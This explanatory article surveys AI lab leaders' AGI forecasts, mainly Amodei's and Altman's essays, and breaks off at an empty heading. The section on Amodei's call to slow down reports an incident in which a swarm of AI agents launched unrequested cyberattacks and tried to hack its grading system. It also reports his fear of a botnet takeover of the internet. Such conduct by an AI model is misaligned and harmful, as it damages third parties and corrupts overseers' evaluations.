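# What AI Lab Leaders Expect from AGI in the Next Five Years, and How Well They Forecast

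## What is being forecast, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. The heads of the companies building the most capable AI models expect it within a few years, and some of them think it has begun to arrive. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached it (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). In October Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that it was two to three years away.

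Outside experts mostly expect AGI to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the spring of 2026 it asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert's answer was about 2050.

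That gap of roughly twenty years exists partly because the two groups disagree about the technology and partly because they are answering different questions.

### The forecasters

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

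On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The new job leaves Hassabis more time for AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. In a memo to staff, he described AGI as feeling "close at hand" (9to5Google, 2026, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*).

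All four have seen, or are in a position to see, models that the public has not, and they know what their companies plan to spend. They also raise money and sell products based on their predictions. Neither their access nor their financial interest shows whether they are right, but the financial interest is a good reason to want forecasts from people with less at stake.

They are extrapolating from models that are already very capable. By December 2026 the strongest ones work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman was introducing, can lay out a printed circuit board, build a three-dimensional city scene and fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which a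 model may find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

### Two meanings of "five years"

A forecast about "the next five years" may describe the world in 2031 or the first five years after AGI arrives, whenever that is.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Anyone can check that prediction in January 2031. Amodei's best-known forecast is a century of progress in biology within five to ten years, but that period begins only when "powerful AI" exists, Amodei's preferred term for something like AGI. The progress should be complete between 2033 and 2038 if powerful AI arrives in 2028, or between 2050 and 2055 if it arrives in 2045. In either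 case, disappointing medical progress in 2031 would be weak evidence against the forecast.

It is sometimes unclear when the period a forecast covers begins. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in June 2026 that AI would bring ten times the change of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a century's transformation in a decade. The forecast is about the 2030s if that decade begins soon, but about a later period if it begins with AGI and AGI takes a long time to arrive.

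Forecasts about the years before AGI also deserve more trust than forecasts about the years after it. Forecasters can at least extend existing trends in spending, computing power and what models can do until AGI arrives. They have nothing comparable for the period afterward, which Hassabis called "uncharted territory" in a World Economic Forum session titled "The Day After AGI".

For the world to be transformed by 2031, the most dramatic outcome, AGI must arrive soon and society must change quickly afterward. If a reader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and gives society a 50% chance of changing that fast in the three years left, the probability of the dramatic outcome is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

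### Capability, deployment and transformation

There is a further question of which event the date refers to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that language models drafted and researchers at the research organisation RAND directed and checked, separate three stages:

1. **Capability.** A system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
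2. **Deployment.** People and firms have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working, though the broad effects have yet to appear.
3. **Transformation.** The effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be correct, because a laboratory could build the system before 2030 and hospitals, courts and factories could then take another fifteen years to reorganise around it.

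Electricity is the usual precedent for a long gap between adopting a technology and seeing its economic effects. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The comparison may be misleading, though, because software spreads through existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

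The gap between the first two stages is easier to observe because companies now create it on purpose. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing, gave it first to a limited set of organisations, and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, so the capability existed before most customers could use it. Outsiders who date AGI by what is on sale will therefore tend to give a later date than insiders who date it by what is running in the lab.

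Capability is also the stage that is hardest to date with confidence. A benchmark can show that a model does a narrow task well, but the broad abilities that matter most may be hard to confirm in tests. Brockman appealed to future hindsight, saying that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra*.

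### Definitions of AGI

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Definitions differ in how much of human work a machine must be able to do and how well it must do it.

| Definition | What the AI must cover | How good it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion (close to OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | At or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), older wording | Most human professions | As good as a typical human |
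| HLMI, as in recent surveys of AI researchers | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers, without help |
| LEAP's 2026 milestone | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Human-level cognition in every respect (Hassabis) | All human cognitive abilities | Up to the best scientists and artists |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Most fields, for weeks at a time without supervision | Smarter than a Nobel laureate, and running as millions of fast copies |

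Economic task completion is the loosest of these, mainly because "most" leaves open which tasks count and what share of them is enough. A company could meet it with a system that fails badly at a fair amount of work. The recent version of HLMI is the strictest on coverage because "every task" includes physical work, which requires capable robots as well as capable software. It shares a name with the older and much easier version, so it is worth checking which one a quoted survey result refers to.

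Considering cognitive abilities alone, Hassabis sets the highest bar. At Davos he said he meant "all" of them, including the creativity people most admire in scientists. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would involve training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes the test alongside the October forecast.

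Amodei's definition of powerful AI is stricter than Hassabis's definition of AGI in some ways and looser in others. It requires brilliance only in most fields, so a system could meet it while lacking some ordinary human ability that Hassabis requires. A machine that matched people in every respect but was slow and expensive to run could meet Hassabis's definition but not Amodei's. Speed and the number of copies matter to Amodei because he is forecasting how much work AI will do, and a single artificial genius would not do a century's worth of work.

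These differences change the forecast dates a great deal. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound similar.

They also explain how Brockman could declare in September that the AGI era had begun while Hassabis, a month later, still thought AGI was two to three years away. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Experts who disputed the claim pointed out that it was a statement about general ability based on results from particular tests. One of those tests, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently a system adapts to new problems. Astra did extremely well on it, but the group that tested the model still declined to call it AGI. One expert in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* doubted that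 there would ever be a single test for AGI, given what "general" means.

Some researchers have tried to use a score instead of arguing over the definition of AGI. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking drawn from the psychology of intelligence, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the main weaknesses. Scoring each area is useful because it shows where models are strong and where they are poor. But someone still has to decide whether a very high total with one serious gap counts as general intelligence.

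Although Altman has some reason to call AGI "not a super useful term", agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, because lab leaders also disagree about what the machines will be able to do. At Davos, Amodei expected "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, while Hassabis called the systems of the day "nowhere near" human-level AGI and thought one or two further breakthroughs might be necessary. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

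### The forms a forecast takes

A full forecast would be a curve showing the probability that AGI arrives by each date. Public statements nearly always give one point on that curve, and different speakers choose different points.

An earliest date marks where the curve begins to rise. A median marks where it crosses 50%. Take two imaginary forecasters:

| | By end of 2026 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2045 |
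|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 50% | 90% |

The first forecaster can honestly say that AGI could come "as early as 2026". The second would never say that, but would say "50% by 2030". The first thinks AGI by 2030 is half as likely as the second does, and has a median fifteen years later, but a headline writer would probably present the first as bolder. If 2026 ends without AGI, the first forecaster has not been wrong, because "as early as" commits the speaker to very little. A single outcome can't refute the 50% claim either, but we can score many such claims together by checking whether about half come true.

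In a May 2026 interview, Hassabis gave both a central expectation for AGI, around 2030, and an earlier possibility, 2029 or even sooner. The longform.social summary of the interview, *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* (2026), uses the earlier date in its title.

Musk was blunter, saying "I think we'll hit AGI in 2026", as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. This implies a probability above one half and has a deadline of December 31, 2026. But the forecast doesn't define AGI, so Musk could point to Brockman's announcement and call it correct.

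It is harder to tell how much a forecast has changed when it is given as a range without a probability. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance "within the decade", and elsewhere he spoke of five to ten years. In April he called AGI within five years very likely. By June his range was three to five years, give or take one, and by October it was two to three. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, sets out this sequence, though other outlets report somewhat different figures along the way. His timelines clearly got shorter, but only the January statement included a numerical probability, so it is hard to say how much his confidence changed and how much only his phrasing did.

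The last form is the conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how far progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, if certain hypothetical developments occurred. Such questions distinguish people who doubt that the first event will happen from people who doubt that it would matter.

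The panel date of about 2050 is conditional, because respondents had to assume that the milestone would arrive this century. A panellist who answers 2050 but sees a 20% chance that it will not arrive by 2100 gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of the remaining 80%. Without the assumption, that panellist's median would be later than 2050. The gap between anyone with such doubts and the lab leaders is therefore wider than the gap between the two headline dates.

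## Anthropic's Dario Amodei: a century of progress in five to ten years

Dario Amodei has published his expectations in long essays, so his reasoning is easier to examine than that of someone who forecasts mainly in interviews. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes what the world might look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. He said only that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He called his predictions guesses and expected many of the details to be wrong.

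His boldest claim is about biology, where he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in those five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". This prediction depends on a particular kind of AI and on a theory of what would limit it.

### Powerful AI

In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains that he avoids the term AGI because it is imprecise and has picked up hype and science-fiction baggage. He describes a system instead, probably similar to today's language models, with these properties:

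- It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can do whatever a person can do when working remotely, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when a good employee would.
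- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate problems or collaborate.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The speed and number of copies are less speculative than how capable and independent each one would be. Models in 2024 already read and wrote 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and Amodei based his figure of millions of copies on the expected size of computing clusters by about 2027.

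### Returns to intelligence

Amodei argues that millions of AI geniuses could not transform the world in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the opposite view, that extra intelligence would add very little because data and social habits already limit the pace of progress.

His own position borrows from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can play the part of the missing planes:

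- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, so smarter physicists might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a huge increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
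- People and institutions set limits. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws do not bend. Nothing travels faster than light, and chips become unreliable if engineers pack in too many transistors.

Amodei expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen over time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, or it might help redesign the clinical trial system. If he is right, progress should be slowest just after powerful AI arrives.

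Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI research in another footnote. He wrote that powerful AI would probably help build still more powerful AI, but that this would matter less than people imagine because other factors would end up setting the pace of science. This claim needed more argument than a footnote, because if AI goes far beyond the level of a Nobel laureate during the five to ten years, it might also find ways around those limits faster than he allows for. By 2026 he was much more worried about AI building AI.

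### Why biology would speed up tenfold

Amodei, who started his career as a biologist, has in mind an AI that works as a virtual biologist. It would design experiments, run them with robots or tell human researchers what to do, and invent new methods of measurement. Many biologists doubt that AI will change their field, arguing that it can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or make it better. Amodei replies that they are thinking of the wrong kind of AI.

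He then argues that biology depends on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that there is about one major one a year and that together they arguably drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools, such as CRISPR (a technique for editing genes), cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

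- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck or lengthy searching.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing.
- The successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so money was probably not the main constraint.
- Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large number of researchers could pursue them at once.

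The evidence is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. Biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to learn what the CRISPR sequences did in bacteria, and a cleverer scientist would have needed to do them too. Scientists who have made one major discovery also get better funding and students, which would help them make another even if they were no more skilled than their rivals. The forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on how much of the delay between discoveries comes from a shortage of ideas and how much from waiting for results.

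Amodei stops short of predicting a hundredfold speed-up because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that a century of biology includes five years of experiments that must happen one after another and that nobody can shorten. If AI did all the other work a hundred times faster, the century would still take about six years, a speed-up of 17 times. Doing the other work a thousand times faster would save less than one more year.

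The same reasoning explains how Amodei can be open, in the essay, to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. More copies of the AI could run more projects at once, but they could not finish any single chain of experiments before its waiting time was up. The 1,000-year figure makes sense only if later discoveries do not need much longer chains than earlier ones.

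Clinical trials look like the most obvious obstacle. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months. Regulators move faster when a treatment works very well, and approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If a very effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, and researchers need only a few attempts, trials fit within five to ten years. Treatments for ageing are harder to test that quickly because ageing takes decades, so Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers that would show sooner whether they work.

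### The medical predictions

Amodei chose the items on his list by asking what human scientists could achieve in the next hundred years without AI. He then predicted that those achievements would come in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

| Condition | What Amodei expects | What he thinks might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving drug-resistant strains, and diseases that persist because of poverty |
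| Cancer | A fall of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases | Some rare and difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening, and possibly cures for most existing patients | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage in people who already have it |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD | Conditions tied to brain structure, such as psychopathy |
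| Ageing | A human lifespan of about 150 years, double today's | Doubt about whether it has worked, since nobody may know within ten years |

Some of these predictions go further than the trends he cites. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. At that rate, they would be 87% lower after a century, and the predicted 95% fall would take almost 150 years. AI would therefore have to do somewhat more than compress a century of progress at the present pace.

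The lifespan prediction has the weakest support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei says another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, whereas living to 150 requires slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges this difference, and points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and to turtles that live for 200 years. These examples show that longer lives are possible in some animals, but not that a treatment for people is a few years away.

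Amodei says he is no expert in psychiatry, but he expects help with mental illness from new drugs, better tools for recording and changing the activity of neurons, behavioural treatment, and ideas from the study of artificial neural networks.

### Poor countries, governance and work

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine because economies depend heavily on human behaviour and institutions. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within those five to ten years. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

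Amodei calculates that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's income per person, as it stood when he wrote, in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, that rate gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level, and population growth would make that level harder to reach.

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and thinks it could strengthen propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to their adversaries, and then share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely".

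Amodei had the fewest answers about work. In 2024 he expected people to stay employed for a while even after powerful AI arrived, because if AI did 90% of a job, people could concentrate on the other 10% and each produce far more. He thought AI would eventually become too good and too cheap for this to continue, and that society would then need a different economic system. He suspected that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

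### Powerful AI in one to two years

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. He saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive in one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive in the next few.

Amodei relies mainly on scaling laws, which are based on measurements showing that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and training. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Three years earlier, models had struggled with primary-school arithmetic. If improvement continued at that rate, he argued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He added that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that one generation of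 AI might be building the next by itself in one to two years.

Most of the essay is about danger. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and working ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would worry that they might be hostile, that terrorists might use them for mass destruction, or that a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work, and change might come too fast for society to stay stable. Amodei thinks there is a real risk that AI will turn against people, because developers cannot yet reliably control what they train. He does not think this is inevitable, or that theory alone makes it probable, and he considers humanity's odds good if people act decisively.

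Amodei's remedies include better data on jobs, more progressive taxation and large-scale philanthropy. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

The growth forecast changed between the two essays. In January Amodei wrote that *Machines of Loving Grace* had suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible. But the 20% in that essay was his best case for developing countries, which have more room to catch up. It is a much stronger claim about the whole economy, since output doubles in about seven years at 10% growth and in less than four at 20%.

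### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei first made his most quoted forecast in 2025. He repeated it in the January essay, writing that AI could "displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years. Press accounts from Davos that month reported him as predicting the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, a far larger claim because it includes experienced lawyers, accountants and managers as well as new graduates.

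Amodei wrote "could", which is weaker than "will", and later in the same essay he describes these jobs as "disrupted", which could mean that they change a great deal without disappearing. Counting from 2025, the period ends in 2030. He chose a range as long as five years because he expects many firms to adopt AI slowly, although he expects powerful AI, which could technically do most or all jobs, well before then. He agreed with critics that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs in January 2026.

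Amodei knows the usual objection, that people have always found new work after machines took over the old. His example is farming. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. As machines took over more of the work, each farmer produced more, and when machines could do nearly all of it people moved to factories and later to offices. He gives several reasons to expect AI to be different:

- It is improving much faster than earlier machines did, so workers have less time to adjust.
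- It covers a wide range of mental work. A graduate who cannot find a job in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI may be taking over the junior work in all of them at once.
- It tends to match weaker workers before stronger ones. It may therefore displace people of lower ability across many occupations, and retraining might not help them.
- Developers can quickly fix its weaknesses, which removes the leftover tasks that would otherwise keep people employed.

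The breadth of AI is the most important of these. Amodei concedes that speed alone would make the transition painful but wouldn't prevent an eventual recovery. But if AI can also learn whatever new jobs appear, displaced workers have no obvious jobs to move into. He thinks physical work will protect workers only temporarily because AI will speed up robotics, and he is less certain about jobs in which people value human contact.

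He had also become less hopeful about comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade by specialising in what they do relatively best, even when someone else is better at everything. In January he argued that the principle might fail if AI were thousands of times more productive than people. Even a small cost of dealing with human workers could then outweigh the benefit of hiring them, and those who found work might earn very little.

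### From racing ahead to slowing down

In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", or until sometime between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so powerful AI might arrive before any rules for it. He wanted the United States to regulate advanced models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block the release of models that fail.

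On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to slow how fast they make their models more capable. In January he had argued that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Altman and Musk quickly backed the new essay. Amodei called the pace of progress a "warning sign" in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

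Amodei said he changed his mind because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he had played down in his 2024 footnote.

His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to its task, and tried to hack the system grading its work. The damage was small. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was warning about what could happen without better safeguards, so the absence of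 such an attack in that period would not by itself prove him wrong.

Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones.

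### Dates that depend on policy

Until September, Amodei's dates described what would happen if companies improved AI about as fast as they could. Once he asks them to slow down, his dates also depend on whether they agree.

The same applies to his medical forecast. In October 2024 he wrote that if powerful AI arrived early, his list of cures would be 7 to 12 years away, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which covers the same period. He was no longer counting from the arrival of powerful AI, so the forecast now works only if powerful AI is more or less here. If the world took the extra year or two he asks for in the same essay, the period would shift to 2032–2038.

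A slowdown also makes the forecasts harder to judge. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, Amodei may have overestimated the technology, or companies may have slowed down as he advised. Anyone checking would need to know how much the slowdown had delayed progress.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely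 more than a few months apart. Six weeks is still short compared with the uncertainty in his forecasts, which runs to years.

The law he wants would have a larger effect. It would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the announcement (Parekh, 2026). If a company trained three such models a year, it would be unable to use its newest one for this research between half and three-quarters of the time. Progress would slow by less than that, because the company could keep using its older models.

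Anthropic's delay pushes back its own date for reaching powerful AI, but a competitor that did not wait could still get there on the original schedule. This is one reason Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### What could prove him wrong

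Amodei names several ways he could be wrong. The most basic, he writes in the January essay, is that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine". He says the trend has a decade of evidence behind it but is not guaranteed to continue. If it stopped, his dates for powerful AI would prove wrong within a few years, and the later developments he forecasts would be delayed.

Even if AI does advance quickly, the dangers might not materialise. He accepts that the labour market may absorb the shock, as it did when farming declined, though he "would bet pretty strongly against it". Slow adoption by firms could delay job losses, but he thinks it would not prevent them.

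Amodei's medical forecast could fail even with powerful AI, if data, experiments and institutions limit science more than he believes. He disagrees with that view but writes that it is not "crazy", and he credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising it as a serious concern. This mistake would take the longest to detect, because he expects these limits to slow progress most in the first years after powerful AI arrives. A slow start would therefore fit both his forecast and the view that it is wrong.

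## OpenAI's Sam Altman: AGI arrives and daily life changes slowly at first

Sam Altman also expects daily life to change slowly at first, but for a different reason. Amodei thinks experiments and institutions will hold back progress in the first years, while Altman thinks progress will be fast from the beginning and people will get used to each advance before the next one arrives. A company could therefore build AGI without altering most people's days much right away, though the effects could still add up to an enormous change within a decade or two.

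Altman makes this case in short blog posts and interviews. He usually hedges, so the exact wording of his forecasts matters.

### The essays of 2024 and 2025

Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible within "a few thousand days". Two thousand days after publication is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. He reasoned that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had improved predictably as developers put more resources into it. He admitted that superintelligence might take longer, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*.

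Altman sounded surer in January 2025, when he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not say there what the traditional understanding was. In an interview published at about the same time and quoted by VentureBeat, he said AGI would "probably" arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029.

A month later, Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) loosely defined AGI as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". He expected astonishing economic growth but wrote that "life will go on mostly the same in the short run".

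Altman gave the fullest statement of his view in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast to predict what comes next, and an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can turn back. Yet Altman found the experience so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

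Altman wrote that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in "the most important ways", because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He thought the decade would probably be unlike any before it in other important ways, because intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant". Both statements could be true, but the first is almost impossible to get wrong, because people could still do those things whatever happened to their jobs.

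### Why a large change might feel small

Altman expects daily life to change slowly at first mainly because people adapt. They were amazed when AI wrote a beautiful paragraph, and soon wanted to know when it would write a beautiful novel. When it made useful medical diagnoses, they began asking when it would develop cures. "Wonders become routine", he wrote, and then people expect them as a minimum.

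These examples show that people quickly stop being surprised, but finding new work or reorganising a school is harder. To argue that people will adapt in those ways too, Altman points to history, especially the new jobs that followed the Industrial Revolution. He also thinks people will keep finding ways to be useful to one another because they care about other people and not much about machines. He accepts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. In December 2025 he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that he was worried about the rate of change and that the world might not give people enough time to adapt (Fortune, 2025).

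His next reason is that exponential growth has no obvious turning point. If AI capability doubled every year, AI would always be twice as good as it was a year earlier, so no year would stand out as the takeoff. After ten years, though, it would be about 1,000 times as capable. Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

But smooth improvement can have sudden effects. A small gain in capability might let a model break into a computer network that it couldn't breach before. Altman's argument works best for uses where a little more capability brings a little more benefit.

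He also wrote in *Three Observations* that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. At the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, it would still cost $250. Altman says the price of processing text fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is even faster than his rule. A tenfold annual fall would have produced a drop of roughly 20 to 30 times over that period.

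Falling prices help explain why the eventual change could be so large. They give less reason to expect a slow start, since cheap products usually spread faster than expensive ones. Altman answers that AI may resemble the transistor, which spread through almost all of the economy until people stopped thinking about it.

### How small steps would compound

Altman's other two observations are about the cost of producing intelligence and its value. He says a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. One step up might cost $1 billion, the next $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion.

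Altman sees no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially soon, because he argues that the value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially", meaning that each equal step in intelligence multiplies the value by more than the last one did. Suppose that four steps, each requiring a tenfold increase in spending, multiplied the value by 2, 5, 12 and 30. Something worth 1 at the start would be worth 2, then 10, then 120, then 3,600. The first two steps would increase value by less than spending, but the last would multiply value thirtyfold. Altman supports his claim about cost with a price comparison, but he gives no measurements for his claim about value, and the argument for continued investment depends on it.

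*The Gentle Singularity* also describes several ways progress could speed itself up. AI helps researchers build better AI, which Altman called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. If people built the first million humanoid robots, those robots might eventually mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots and chips. He wrote that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different" if AI allowed researchers to do a decade's work in a year or a month.

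The possibility of a decade of research taking only a month is hard to reconcile with the word "gentle". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thanked Altman for the essay but criticised it in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* for trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when he thought that by default it would not be. Altman's evidence that people adapt comes from a period when AI was weaker than people in many ways, so it is much less informative about what would happen if research sped up that much.

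### OpenAI's dated milestones

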